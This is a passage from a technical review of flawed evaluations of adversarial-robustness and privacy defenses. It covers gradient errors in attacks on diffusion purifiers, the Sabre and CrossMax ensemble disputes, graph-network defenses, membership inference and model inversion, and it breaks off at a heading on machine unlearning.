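| Problem | Cause | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Too few random draws | An average over 10–20 purifications is still noisy | All random purifiers |
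| Mismatched time steps | Rounding differs between the forward run and the recomputation | DiffPure, especially with many steps |
| Unreproduced noise | The recomputation draws new noise | Purifiers with random guidance |
| Missing guidance gradients | The attack ignores the input's direct effect on each step | GDMP and MimicDiffusion |
| Misapplied surrogate | The code mixes small and large steps | DiffHammer's results for all defenses |

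Kassis and colleagues computed the averaged gradient for one CIFAR-10 image 20 times and measured how much the results differed. The differences shrank as the average included more random draws, up to about 64. Earlier evaluators had used 10 to 20 draws, partly because standard attack code ran the purifications one after another. DiffGrad runs up to 128 at once, which makes each averaged gradient up to 41 times faster to compute.

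The diffusion network takes the current time as input along with the image, because the time indicates how far denoising has progressed. A widely used library, torchsde, stores this time in a different number format from ordinary Python code. If the checkpointing code uses the ordinary format, small rounding differences build up and the recomputed steps no longer match the originals. At DiffPure's usual 100 steps, Kassis and colleagues found that the error in the gradient was as large as the correct gradient. They measured this on a single image and wrote only that several earlier teams "likely" used the library, so the effect on each published result is uncertain.

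Plain DiffPure adds fresh noise to the image at each step. This noise doesn't affect the step's derivative, so failing to reproduce it does little harm, but the failure can matter if the guidance itself is random. Kassis and colleagues also found a relative error of about 0.007% caused by the graphics card using different calculation routines.

At each step, GDMP guides purification by moving the partly cleaned image x̂ against the gradient of a distance D(x̂, x), where x is the original input. The input therefore affects the result through both the initial noisy image and the guidance at every step, but ordinary checkpointing code backpropagates only through the initial image. Because the guidance is already a gradient, backpropagating through it requires a gradient of a gradient, which standard software doesn't compute by default. On one test image, leaving out the guidance path produced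 an error more than 10,000 times as large as the correct gradient.

MimicDiffusion shows the effect most clearly. It starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so code that leaves out the guidance gradients gives an attack almost no useful direction. The original paper reported 92.67% robust accuracy. With the gradients restored and 128 purifications per image, Kassis and colleagues measured 2.73% worst-case robustness. Even when they took the most common label across those purifications, accuracy was 25.78%.

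DiffHammer's code ran the defense with small steps and stored the resulting images, then computed gradients as if larger steps had produced them. Lee and Kim's surrogate method uses the same large steps to produce the images and to compute the gradients. At DiffHammer's settings, the mismatch again produced an error about as large as the correct gradient.

DiffGrad's correctness is easy to check because its forward run saves the image after every step, so the evaluator can compare each recomputed image with the saved one. Kassis and colleagues report an exact match at all steps.

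### Majority vote

DiffPure normally purifies an image once and accepts the resulting label. Kassis and colleagues proposed purifying it K times and returning the most common label, MVᴷ(x). The robust accuracy of this version is

Majority vote = 1 − (1/S) · Σⱼ 1[ MVᴷ(xⱼ) ≠ yⱼ ]

where yⱼ is the correct label and the bracket counts as 1 when the vote is wrong. In the earlier example with p = 0.2, the chance that more than half of ten purifications fail is below 1%, while the chance that at least one fails is 89%.

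The table lists results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16 are a smaller and a larger version of the same classifier design. The two DiffHammer results are the ones Kassis and colleagues quote for comparison.

| Source | Classifier | Limit | Attack and gradients | Purifications in the score | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 8/255 | AutoAttack, adjoint | 1 | 70.64% |
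| Lee and Kim | WRN-28-10 | 8/255 | PGD, surrogate | 1 | 46.84% |
| Liu and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 8/255 | PGD with 20 steps, checkpointing | 1 | 55.96% |
| Liu and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 8/255 | PGD with 200 steps, checkpointing | 1 | 48.93% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 8/255 | AutoAttack, DiffGrad | 1 | 48.05% |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 8/255 | PGD, faulty surrogate | Worst of 10 | 36.91% |
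| Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 8/255 | DiffHammer, faulty surrogate | Worst of 10 | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 8/255 | AutoAttack, DiffGrad | Worst of 10 | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 8/255 | AutoAttack, DiffGrad | Majority of 10 | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 8/255 | AutoAttack, DiffGrad | Majority of 128 | 47.72% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | Perceptual | Low-frequency, DiffGrad | Majority of 128 | 3.13% |

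GDMP did worse than DiffPure. Its worst-case robustness was 31.05% when measured with DiffHammer's code but 7.03% with DiffGrad, and a majority vote of ten raised the latter only to 16.8%.

Voting changes the defense, so 39.45% is not a corrected figure for DiffPure as Nie and colleagues published it. Purifying more copies also takes longer. On one A100 graphics card, purifying one copy of a CIFAR-10 image took 5.29 seconds, ten copies took 6.54 and 128 copies took 26.53.

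### Separating the gradients from the scoring

Both figures use the same classifier, bound and scoring rule, so the fall from 36.91% to 17.19% comes from a stronger attack. The repaired gradients were probably the main cause, but the switch from PGD to AutoAttack may also have contributed.

Kassis and colleagues ran more informative tests under a single scoring rule. Under a majority vote of ten, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 72.27% against BPDA, 43.75% against a correctly built surrogate and 39.45% against the exact gradient. Most of the drop came from replacing BPDA, while going from the surrogate to the exact gradient changed the result on only 11 of the 256 test images. The scoring rule had a much larger effect than this last change, since robust accuracy against the same exact-gradient attack is 17.19% if one failure in ten counts and 39.45% if the majority decides.

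For a single purification, Kassis and colleagues compared their robust accuracy of 48.05% with 62.11% from Liu and colleagues and 48.28% from Lee and Kim, and concluded that their gradients were better than both. Neither comparison is sound. The 62.11% is the AutoAttack result from before Liu and colleagues fixed the bug. The 48.28% equals Lee and Kim's average of 46.84% plus its reported standard deviation of 1.44 points. The exact gradients did slightly worse than the 46.84% average, although Kassis and colleagues ran only 10 attack steps and Lee and Kim ran 200.

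Kassis and colleagues also repeated Liu and colleagues' 20-purification test and lowered the result from 56.25% to 30.86%. They counted an attack as successful if any of the 20 purifications failed, whereas Liu and colleagues describe using the 20 purifications to choose the most effective adversarial image. Some of the 25-point drop may therefore come from the difference in scoring.

Better gradients and longer attacks thus account for most of the fall from 70.64% to the high forties, and the further fall to 17% is largely due to letting the attacker retry. Whether the lower figure is relevant depends on the application. As Kassis and colleagues point out, a spammer can resend a message as often as they like. An attacker gets only one chance against a system that acts on a single image. All the corrected figures are well below the 73.71% of the best adversarially trained model on RobustBench.

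The worst-case figure may also be somewhat too low for an attacker with only ten tries. Kassis and colleagues checked ten purifications at each of up to 100 attack steps and stopped at the first failure, so an image could face as many as 1,000 random purifications. Some images may have failed by chance and would survive another ten. Chance can't explain all the failures, though, because the result was about the same (17.58%) with 128 purifications per step. Scoring the final images on fresh noise would show whether the figure is too low.

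### Are special attacks necessary?

*DiffAttack* (2023) argued that existing attacks failed against diffusion purification because of unusable gradients, memory limits and randomness. It added a separate loss at each denoising step to disrupt the denoising, which reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.88% with one purification. Kassis and colleagues argued that neither this loss nor DiffHammer's weighting of purifications is needed, because an ordinary attack with correct gradients already changes what the purifier produces.

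Purification is commonly expected to work because a perfect diffusion model would almost always return a natural image close to the input, and very rarely an adversarial one. But a real diffusion model uses a network to choose the direction of each denoising step, and that network is itself vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Kassis and colleagues showed mathematically that following the average gradient through the purifier shifts the distribution of its outputs towards images that the classifier gets wrong. They describe this as changing the network's parameters, but the attack changes only the network's behavior on the altered input, not its stored weights. The proof gives the direction of the attack, but experiments are needed to measure how far an attacker can get within a given bound.

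The experiments by Kassis and colleagues mostly support their argument. When they rebuilt both special attacks with DiffGrad and used majority voting, DiffAttack matched the ordinary attack on DiffPure, and DiffHammer beat it by only three images. On GDMP, DiffHammer did clearly worse than the ordinary attack, leaving 25.39% accuracy compared with 16.8%. But under the worst-case rule, DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 10.16%, seven points lower than the ordinary attack did. Kassis and colleagues dismissed this as random variation, but the difference is 18 of 256 images, and DiffHammer was designed to cause at least one failure.

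### The low-frequency attack

With majority voting, DiffPure kept some robustness, so Kassis and colleagues tried a low-frequency attack. PGD alters each pixel separately, and the purifier's noise easily covers such fine detail. The low-frequency attack passes the image through a series of filters that blend each pixel with its neighbours, and it learns separate blending weights for every pixel. The resulting changes spread smoothly over larger areas and survive the noise better.

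With majority voting over 128 purifications, this attack reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 3% for DiffPure and below 1% for GDMP. On ImageNet, with eight purifications, no tested model kept more than 0.39% accuracy. Using an adversarially trained classifier after DiffPure did not help, as accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 0.78%.

These results belong to a different threat model, which limits LPIPS to 0.05 instead of limiting the change in each pixel to 8/255. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to a person. Kassis and colleagues chose the threshold from earlier work and published sample images to show that the changes are hard to see. The attack is good evidence that diffusion purification fails against subtle changes in general, but it does not lower the measured upper bound on robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, which remains 39–48% under majority voting.

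### Defenses from 2026

*TARO* (2026) reports that its new purifier withstands the low-frequency attack. In its evaluation, two standard diffusion purifiers fell to 0.0% accuracy, while TARO and a related method kept substantially more. The test averaged three trials but used only 64 images and 20 random draws per step, compared with 128 draws in the original CIFAR-10 attack. TARO's designers also built adversarial images against a version of DiffPure and tried them on TARO, but transferred images are usually a weaker test than a direct attack. No independent re-test of TARO appears to have been published by early December 2026, so the evidence for its robustness comes from its designers' own evaluation.

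Other recent work still uses approximations that failed on DiffPure. *NADD* (2026) includes PGD with EOT but uses BPDA for some comparisons with other purifiers. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) relies on BPDA with eight random draws per step because full gradients would require too much computation. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 81.45% under BPDA, almost 35 points higher than with their surrogate, so a good result under BPDA is weak evidence that a diffusion purifier is robust.

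*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) uses a stricter test for defenses that clean the pages an AI agent views. For each page, an attacker who knows the defense creates one pixel-level change and one low-frequency change, and the defense is scored on its worst result under fresh noise. Accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% with added random noise. The resources such tests require still limit their size, so the simpler defenses faced the attack on 60 pages, and two published purifiers, SSNI and DiffCAP, on only 20.

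## 2024–2025: two disputes over faulty evaluation code

Diffusion purifiers were hard to test because their gradients are hard to compute. In 2024, two other image defenses led to disputes over errors in a few lines of code. One defense was worthless but looked strong because of an error in its own evaluation code. The other was weak, and an error in the attackers' code made it look completely worthless. Carlini found the first error and was later on the team that made the second.

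### Warning signs in the Sabre paper

*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposed filtering an input's frequencies and reconstructing the input before passing it to a classifier. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), a leading computer security conference. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) found clear signs of gradient masking in *Sabre*'s published results.

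Sabre was more accurate under attack than without one. On Speech Commands, a collection of short recordings of spoken words, its accuracy was 83.57% on unaltered recordings and 95.68% under attack. Diallo and Patras explained that Sabre removes noise from its inputs, which makes them easier to classify. Carlini answered in a blog post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, that an attacker can always submit the input unchanged. That would have left accuracy at 83.57%, a better result for the attacker than the paper's attacks achieved. Filtering may well improve accuracy on noisy recordings, but a competent attacker would not make changes that help the classifier.

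Sabre's reported accuracy at large perturbations was also impossible. Carlini's paper cites a result of 92.66% at ε = 0.5, and in his blog post he reads a value above 60% from a graph of the MNIST results. At that bound an attacker can turn every image grey, so accuracy on the ten MNIST digits can't exceed about 10%. Carlini notes that he and his co-authors had already published this argument twice. The error-correcting ensemble that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 had also shown impossibly high accuracy at large perturbations.

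The paper also compared Sabre with a faulty baseline. It reported an accuracy of about 30% for adversarial training, which was known to reach over 90%. Diallo and Patras had probably trained the baseline badly or tested it under different conditions, since a weak attack can't explain such a low figure. A reader who didn't know the usual figure would have thought Sabre was far ahead of the best earlier method.

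Defenders can catch such errors by first running their evaluation code on a robust network that others have already tested, such as a CIFAR-10 model from RobustBench. If the measured accuracy is much higher than the published figure, their attack is too weak. If it is much lower, they may be scaling the images wrongly or exceeding the perturbation bound.

A year before Sabre, the same conference had accepted another defense whose paper reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time at a perturbation bound of 2.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a bound of 1 is enough to let an attacker replace any image with any other. The paper also reported that the defense withstood an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of an image, which contains nearly all of a typical MNIST digit. Carlini, who by then had broken more than 30 published defenses, guessed that reviewers did not realize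 how hard the problem was. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next such defense at a top security conference before he did.

### Four breaks of Sabre

The masking came from one line in the code that Diallo and Patras released. The line wrapped Sabre's cleaning step in BPDA, with the identity function as the substitute. The step already had usable gradients, and BPDA replaced them with wrong ones. When Carlini removed the wrapper, robust accuracy fell to 0%.

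A simpler filter shows how an unnecessary substitute can stop an attack. Suppose the filter replaces each of two neighbouring pixels with their average, and the gradient of the classifier's loss at the two filtered values is (3, −1). Raising either original pixel raises both filtered values by half as much. The true gradient for each original pixel is therefore ½ × 3 + ½ × (−1) = 1, and PGD using this gradient raises both pixels. With BPDA, PGD uses (3, −1) directly, so it raises the first pixel and lowers the second by the same amount. This leaves the average unchanged, so the loss doesn't change either.

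Diallo and Patras told Carlini that their first release had been incomplete, and they published a new version. It added a component that their paper had not described, which rounds input values to a number of decimal places that depends on ε:

decimals = max( min( −⌊log₁₀(1.25 · ε)⌋ − 1, 1 ), 0 )

The half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. At ε = 0.3, the usual bound for MNIST, the formula gives zero decimals, so every pixel becomes either black (0) or white (1). This undoes some changes, such as when an attacker raises a black pixel to 0.3 and it goes back to 0. Only grey pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the threshold at 0.5. At the CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255, the formula gives one decimal. The thresholds are then only 0.1 apart, and about 63% of possible pixel values are close enough to a threshold for an attacker to push them across it.

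Rounding leaves little or no gradient to follow, so the attack on the new version did need BPDA around this step, but the code didn't include it. Carlini added it, again by changing one line, and robust accuracy fell below baseline.

Diallo and Patras said they had left the extra component out of the paper because space was limited and it was not fundamental to the method. Carlini objected that these claims conflict with the defense's results. He argued that if the component was unnecessary, the defense was insecure without it, and if it was necessary, the paper should have described it. His first attack supports the objection, since the defense had no robust accuracy without the rounding. If the published results came from a fuller version of the code, nobody could have reproduced them from the paper.

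Diallo and Patras then said that this fix was also incomplete and needed another adjustment for CIFAR-10. Over six weeks, Carlini emailed them six times to ask for the code or a description, and he also contacted the conference's program chairs. He received neither the code nor a description, and he published his results on 6 May 2024, about two weeks before the conference.

Later that month, Diallo and Patras sent Carlini new code with about 300 lines of changes. He commented out one line during the attack, and accuracy fell to 0% again. Leaving out a component during an attack can help when the component interferes with the search for adversarial examples but does little to stop them once they are found.

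The July 2024 version of Carlini's paper documents four breaks in all and prints a reply from Diallo and Patras. Apart from that reply, Carlini is the main public source on their correspondence. Anyone with the code can check the breaks without relying on his account, by making the same changes and running the attack again.

### The ensemble defense

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, combined many predictions from one network. Using AutoAttack at the usual bound of 8/255, they reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The CIFAR-10 result was comparable to the three best models on RobustBench, and the CIFAR-100 result was about five points above the best earlier method. They achieved these results without adversarial training, and adding a light version of it raised them to about 78% and 51%.

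The defense first makes four copies of each image at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side. It enlarges the smaller copies to the original size and stacks all four, so the network receives 12 colour channels instead of three. Each copy also gets random noise, a shift of up to three pixels, and small changes in contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the human eye, which constantly makes small movements and sees less detail away from the centre of its view.

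They then took predictions from layers throughout the network as well as from the last one. When an attack made the full network label a dog as a car, the inner layers still mostly recognized a dog. But this attack targeted only the final output, and an attacker who knows about the ensemble can try to fool the inner layers at the same time.

To combine the predictions, the defense uses a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any one predictor. Suppose three predictors give these logits:

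| Predictor | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 1 |
| C, fooled by the attack | 0 | 30 |

Averaging gives 3 for dog and 11 for car, so one confidently wrong predictor makes the result wrong. CrossMax first subtracts each predictor's highest logit from both of its logits, which gives (0, −3), (0, −3) and (−30, 0). Next it subtracts the highest value in each class, which changes nothing here because both are already zero. It then takes the median for each class, 0 for dog and −3 for car, and correctly chooses dog. When combining layers of a single network, it uses a value at a fixed rank, such as the third highest, instead of the median.

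CrossMax makes the network harder to fool by attacking a single predictor, but also makes gradients harder to use. The logit for a class depends heavily on whichever predictor has the middle value, and a small change to the image can change which predictor that is. Fort and Lakshminarayanan described this as a cat-and-mouse game for the attacker. An attack that follows these changes poorly may fail even if many adversarial examples exist.

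A separate test by Keller Jordan, in *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, suggests that this happened with CrossMax. Jordan trained ten ordinary networks and combined them with CrossMax, without the multiple resolutions or inner-layer predictions of the full defense. This ensemble kept 77.8% accuracy when PGD attacked it directly. Images built to attack an ordinary average of the same ten networks reduced the CrossMax ensemble's accuracy to 2.2%, close to the averaged ensemble's 2.4%.

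The stronger result from transferred images is a clear sign of gradient masking. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported only about 17% accuracy for a CrossMax ensemble, which Jordan says is because they used a stronger attack than plain PGD. The test shows that CrossMax added almost no robustness to those ten networks, but does not measure the robustness of the complete defense.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also noted that attacks on their model often changed an image in ways that looked to a person like the target class instead of random noise. They hypothesized that a model with this property will usually be robust too. Others found this evidence persuasive, including the team that later broke the defense.

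### A bound that grew with each round

On 22 November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and colleagues, including Tramèr as the senior member, posted *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, which describes an attack on the full defense. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, each starting from the image produced by the previous round. In the first version of the paper, they reported that the attack reduced the defense's robust accuracy to nearly zero.

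The PGD code limited changes correctly within each round. It compared the altered image with a reference image X and clipped any difference larger than 8/255. But the code that ran the rounds passed the previous round's output to PGD as X, when it should have kept using the original image. If xₙ is the image after n rounds and x₀ is the original, the code enforced

‖xₙ − xₙ₋₁‖∞ ≤ 8/255

when the threat model required

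‖xₙ − x₀‖∞ ≤ 8/255

Each round could therefore add another 8/255, so the total change could reach 8n/255 after n rounds. A pixel that started at 60 could rise to 68 in the first round, 76 in the second and 220 by the twentieth. The table compares this theoretical limit with the largest changes that Fort later measured.

| Rounds | Largest possible change | Measured change | Possible change as share of full pixel range |
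|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8/255 | 8/255 | 3.1% |
| 2 | 16/255 | 15.8/255 | 6.3% |
| 3 | 24/255 | 23.6/255 | 9.4% |
| 4 | 32/255 | 30.54/255 | 12.5% |
| 20 | 160/255 | – | 62.7% |

From the 16th round, the limit exceeded half the pixel range, so the attack could have turned any image into a grey square. No defense could have stopped that, so the near-zero accuracy was not evidence about robustness at 8/255. Sabre's high accuracy at ε = 0.5 was likewise not evidence of robustness.

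This was an integration bug of the kind Zimmermann and colleagues had described. Their test with a planted adversarial example would not have exposed it, because an attack that exceeds its bound finds the planted example more easily.

### How Fort found the error

In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes trying to reproduce the attack with his own code, which tracked the size of the changes, and getting inconsistent results. He then examined the attackers' private code repository and saw that the changes were accumulating. One of their adversarial images differed from the original by about 83/255, which takes at least 11 rounds of accumulation, and the damage was easy to see.

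Zhang agreed with Fort's assessment by email on 10 December 2024, less than three weeks after the paper appeared. Two days later, Tramèr publicly called the error "an unfortunate mistake" and apologized. Fort published his note in January 2025. A corrected version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* followed in February, with an explanation of the bug and thanks to Fort.

With the bound corrected, the attack reduced robust accuracy from 61.8% to between 10.9% and 11.3% on CIFAR-10, and from 47.9% to between 13.6% and 13.8% on CIFAR-100. The error had exaggerated the attack's success, but the defense still lost most of its reported robustness.

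The corrected test used only 100 images per dataset, so a result of 11% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 19%, and a result of 14% has one of roughly 9% to 22%. The sample is too small to estimate the remaining robustness precisely, but large enough to rule out the original claims of 61.8% and 47.9%, which are far above both ranges.

### Fort's reply

Fort argued that the defense was more robust than this test suggested. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues had attacked a demonstration model from a public notebook. Fort ran his own adaptive attack, with the correct bound, on a much stronger version that combined predictions from all 54 layers of a larger network. He measured more than 20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 and called the result preliminary.

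A defense should be tested in its strongest form, so it is fair to object to treating 14% as the final figure for every version. But the 20% comes from an attack by Fort, one of the defense's designers, and his note does not say how many images he used. A better attack could lower this figure too, and it is already less than half of the 48% measured with AutoAttack. Fort and the attackers disagreed about how much robustness remained, but both found far less than the original paper reported.

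Fort also questioned whether every successful attack should count as a failure of the model. The usual test is based on the assumption that a change of 8/255 cannot alter what an image shows. In a November 2024 lecture at the Swiss university EPFL, Fort showed two images from attacks within that bound. One had changed the model's answer from "house" to "road", and the other from "sea" to "mountain". Given a short list of classes, most of the audience chose the same wrong labels as the model.

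If people also see a road in the altered image, "road" may be a reasonable answer, but the benchmark would count it as an error. Fort reported that his attacks changed human perception in this way "not infrequently", and proposed that evaluators check whether an attack has altered the features that people use to recognize an image.

The lecture shows that such images exist but not how common they are. Fort showed two examples, and a short list of possible answers can steer people towards the attacker's label. A better experiment would show people a random sample of successful attacks alongside unaltered images and let them choose from all 100 classes. The question is worth testing because CIFAR images are only 32 × 32 pixels, which leaves little detail to identify a scene.

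However, ambiguous images probably can't explain most of the drop. In Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own comparison, the best earlier method kept about 43% accuracy on CIFAR-100 at the same bound. If such small changes made the correct answer unclear for most images, other models should have had the same difficulty. Allowing for human perception would also raise those models' scores, so the defense would not necessarily move up the ranking.

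The corrected attack also weakens the hypothesis that meaningful-looking changes indicate robustness. Attacks on the ensemble could produce recognizable features of another class, but the model still failed on most images when the changes stayed within the usual bound.

### Checking saved images with a separate script

The corrected *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* describes a simple safeguard. The evaluator saves every altered image and checks it with a separate script against the original data and the original defense. For an ℓ∞ attack, the script has to:

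1. Load the original images and correct labels directly from the dataset.
2. Confirm that no pixel has changed by more than ε and that all values are in the valid range.
3. Load the defense without any changes made for the attack.
4. Run the defense on the saved images, several times if it is random, and count the images it still classifies correctly.

The script must load the original images itself. In the faulty attack, a check inside the PGD function would have compared each image with the previous round's output and found no violation, but a separate script using the originals would have found changes of up to 16/255 after two rounds. The script must also save or convert the images without rounding that changes the result.

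An attacker may search for adversarial examples on any simplified copy of a defense to get better gradients, as Carlini did by commenting out a line of Sabre. The final test should load the original, because only success against the complete defense counts. An evaluator may likewise remove randomness during the search if the script restores it for the final test.

Cinà and colleagues warn that many public libraries contain attacks that nobody has properly checked against the original code. Checking the library would not have caught the errors in either dispute, because they were in the code connecting a standard attack to the defense. The script tests the finished images, so it can catch a violation from any part of the program.

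The four steps can't detect an attack that is too weak. Sabre's first evaluation could have passed them all, since its altered inputs may have stayed within the bound and the defense may really have classified them correctly. Finding the error required examining the impossible results and how the code computed gradients.

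## 2022–2025: graph networks, privacy, unlearning and language models

Researchers working on image classifiers had been warning about weak attacks since 2017. Those working with other kinds of data, or on privacy defenses, often acted on the warning only after someone re-tested their field's best-known methods.

### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network classifies each node in a graph using the features of that node and its neighbours. In Cora ML, a common test set, the nodes are research papers and the edges are citations. An attacker adds or deletes edges within a budget, such as 5% of all edges. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the edges after the network is trained, and in a poisoning attack, before.

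Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, sorted 49 published defenses by how they worked and attacked seven, usually the most cited of each kind. They chose the seven before running any experiment and reported all the results, so they can't have picked only defenses that failed. They left out robust training, the category closest to the adversarial training that had held up on images.

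Almost none of the 49 papers had used an adaptive attack. A typical team had looked at the edges that one existing attack adds, found something unusual about them, and built a filter for it. Jaccard-GCN, for example, deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features. An attacker who knows this adds only edges that the filter will keep, and a first working attack took about half an hour to build.

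SVD-GCN took three days. This defense replaces the graph's adjacency matrix A, which has a 1 wherever two nodes are linked, with a low-rank approximation (LRA) that keeps only the graph's broad structure. Most of an attacker's edges disappear in this step, and its gradients are too unstable to show which would survive. Mujkanovic and colleagues wrote the attacker's changes as a separate matrix δA and used

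LRA(A + δA) ≈ LRA(A) + δA ∘ W(A)

where ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and W(A) estimates how much of each possible change gets through the approximation. The right-hand side has usable gradients. They computed the attack with this substitute and tested the result on the real defense, as with BPDA. Accuracy fell to 9% under evasion and 24% under poisoning, far below that of a network with no defense.

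Poisoned graphs at first worked against another defense, ProGNN, only if the defender trained with the same random seed as the attacker. Mujkanovic and colleagues trained several copies with different seeds and picked one at random for each attack step, much as EOT averages over random draws.

All seven defenses lost a large part of their reported advantage, and many did worse than the undefended network. Mujkanovic and colleagues also published the altered graphs as a quick test to run on new defenses before an adaptive attack.

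### Membership inference

Privacy defenses face a different attacker, who wants to learn about the training data. In membership inference, the attacker guesses whether a particular example was in that data. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) re-tested five defenses on CIFAR-10 in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*.

They built on an existing attack called LiRA. The attacker trains many models of the same kind, some with the example and some without, and records a score for how confidently each model classifies it. If the model under attack gives a score s, the attacker computes

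Λ = N(s; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(s; μ_out, σ²_out)

where each N is a normal distribution fitted to one group's scores. A large Λ means that the example was probably a member. Researchers usually report the share of members that the attack identifies when it wrongly accuses at most 0.1% of non-members.

This share is an average over the whole dataset, which can hide severe leaks of individual records. Aerni and colleagues illustrated this with a hypothetical "defense" that only announces whether one particular person's record was in the training data. On a dataset of 50,000 records, an attacker who uses the announcement gains at most 0.002 percentage points on average, although that person has no privacy. Aerni and colleagues also measured uneven leakage in real models. Using 20,000 undefended models, they found that LiRA identified about 4% of members on average, but it identified the most exposed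 image 99.9% of the time when that image was a member.

Training thousands of models for every defense would take too much compute, so they trained 64 and added 500 canaries to the training data, which are examples designed to be as vulnerable to privacy attacks as the most vulnerable real ones. For ordinary classifiers, images with random wrong labels work well as canaries, because a model can only predict those labels by memorizing them.

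Other defenses needed different canaries. SELENA trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, and a final model learns each example's label only from models that had not seen that example. Its designers had proved that this process leaks nothing about an example when queried on that example alone. The proof does not cover near-duplicates, from which a model can learn the label of an example it never saw. The attack identified 13.8% of mislabeled canaries without duplicates, and 52.7% when each could have a duplicate in the training data. CIFAR-10 contains mislabeled images with near-duplicates, so the situation isn't purely artificial.

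Testing two defenses also required a different attack. One of them, HAMP, replaces the model's confidence values with random ones that keep the classes in the same order. LiRA, which relies on confidence, identified only 2.1% of members. Aerni and colleagues instead checked whether the model correctly labeled 18 shifted or mirrored copies of each image, which nearly tripled the rate. HAMP had hidden the confidence signal that LiRA uses, much as gradient masking hides the gradients used in attacks on image classifiers.

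The new evaluation found from two to more than 50 times as much leakage as the average over ordinary images. For three of the five defenses, both measurements used the LiRA attack, so the entire increase came from measuring the most exposed examples. The ranking also changed. A defense that trains its final model on synthetic images had looked like one of the most private, but the attack identified 72.2% of its canaries, the second-worst result.

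The original papers had also compared their defenses with weak baselines. The standard alternative is DP-SGD, which limits each example's influence on training, adds noise, and provides a mathematical privacy guarantee. A meaningful guarantee requires a lot of noise, so none of the five evaluations had included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy. Aerni and colleagues pointed out that the competing defenses offered no guarantee, so they reduced the noise until DP-SGD reached 91% accuracy and its guarantee was no longer meaningful. Defenses with similar accuracy still leaked at least 5.5 times as much as this DP-SGD model. Two of the five defenses were one or two percentage points more accurate than it, but DP-SGD also protected poorly when tuned to reach about 92% accuracy. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether any method can protect the most exposed examples at that accuracy.

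### Model inversion

In a model inversion attack, the attacker tries to reconstruct what the training data looked like. Against a face-recognition model, the attacker adjusts the input of an image generator until the model classifies the generated face as a chosen person. A separate classifier, the evaluator, then checks whether the reconstruction resembles that person.

In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), Smith, Torp and Breuer found that recent papers in this area often still used one standard attack with fixed settings. They changed the attack's loss function, raised its learning rate tenfold, and tried it on 13 models, including nine with privacy defenses. The table gives some of the results on FaceScrub, a set of celebrity photographs.

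| Model | Identified, standard attack | Identified, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |

Smith and colleagues note that Trap-MID leaks more under the stronger attacks than the undefended model did under the standard attack. The fairer comparison is with the undefended model under the same stronger attacks, whose figure is 96.9%. By that comparison the defenses still reduce leakage, but most reduce it by much less than they did under the standard attack. The effect of the stronger attacks also depends on the data, since on a second set of faces they raised the figure for NegLS only from 34.0% to 35.9%.

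These results changed a conclusion about how privacy relates to robustness. Earlier the same year, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) had reported in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* that three defenses gained privacy only by becoming easier to fool with adversarial examples. A model's clean and robust accuracy predicted its leakage almost perfectly. Newer defenses that disrupt the attacker's gradients, such as NegLS, seemed to avoid this trade-off.

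These exceptions fit the relationship more closely under the stronger attacks. Smith and colleagues fitted the relationship on the original defenses and measured how well it predicted leakage for the others, using a score (pseudo-R²) on which 1 is a perfect prediction. The score was 0.598 with the standard test and 0.655 with the stronger attacks. Replacing the evaluator with an adversarially trained one raised it to 0.701 without the stronger attacks and 0.740 with them. The choice of evaluator therefore mattered at least as much as the attack. For one adversarially trained model, the standard evaluator recognized 43.0% of the reconstructions and the new one recognized 90.1% of the same set. For the undefended model, the standard evaluator recognized 82.3% and the new one 46.3%, so neither can be treated as ground truth.

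### Machine unlearning

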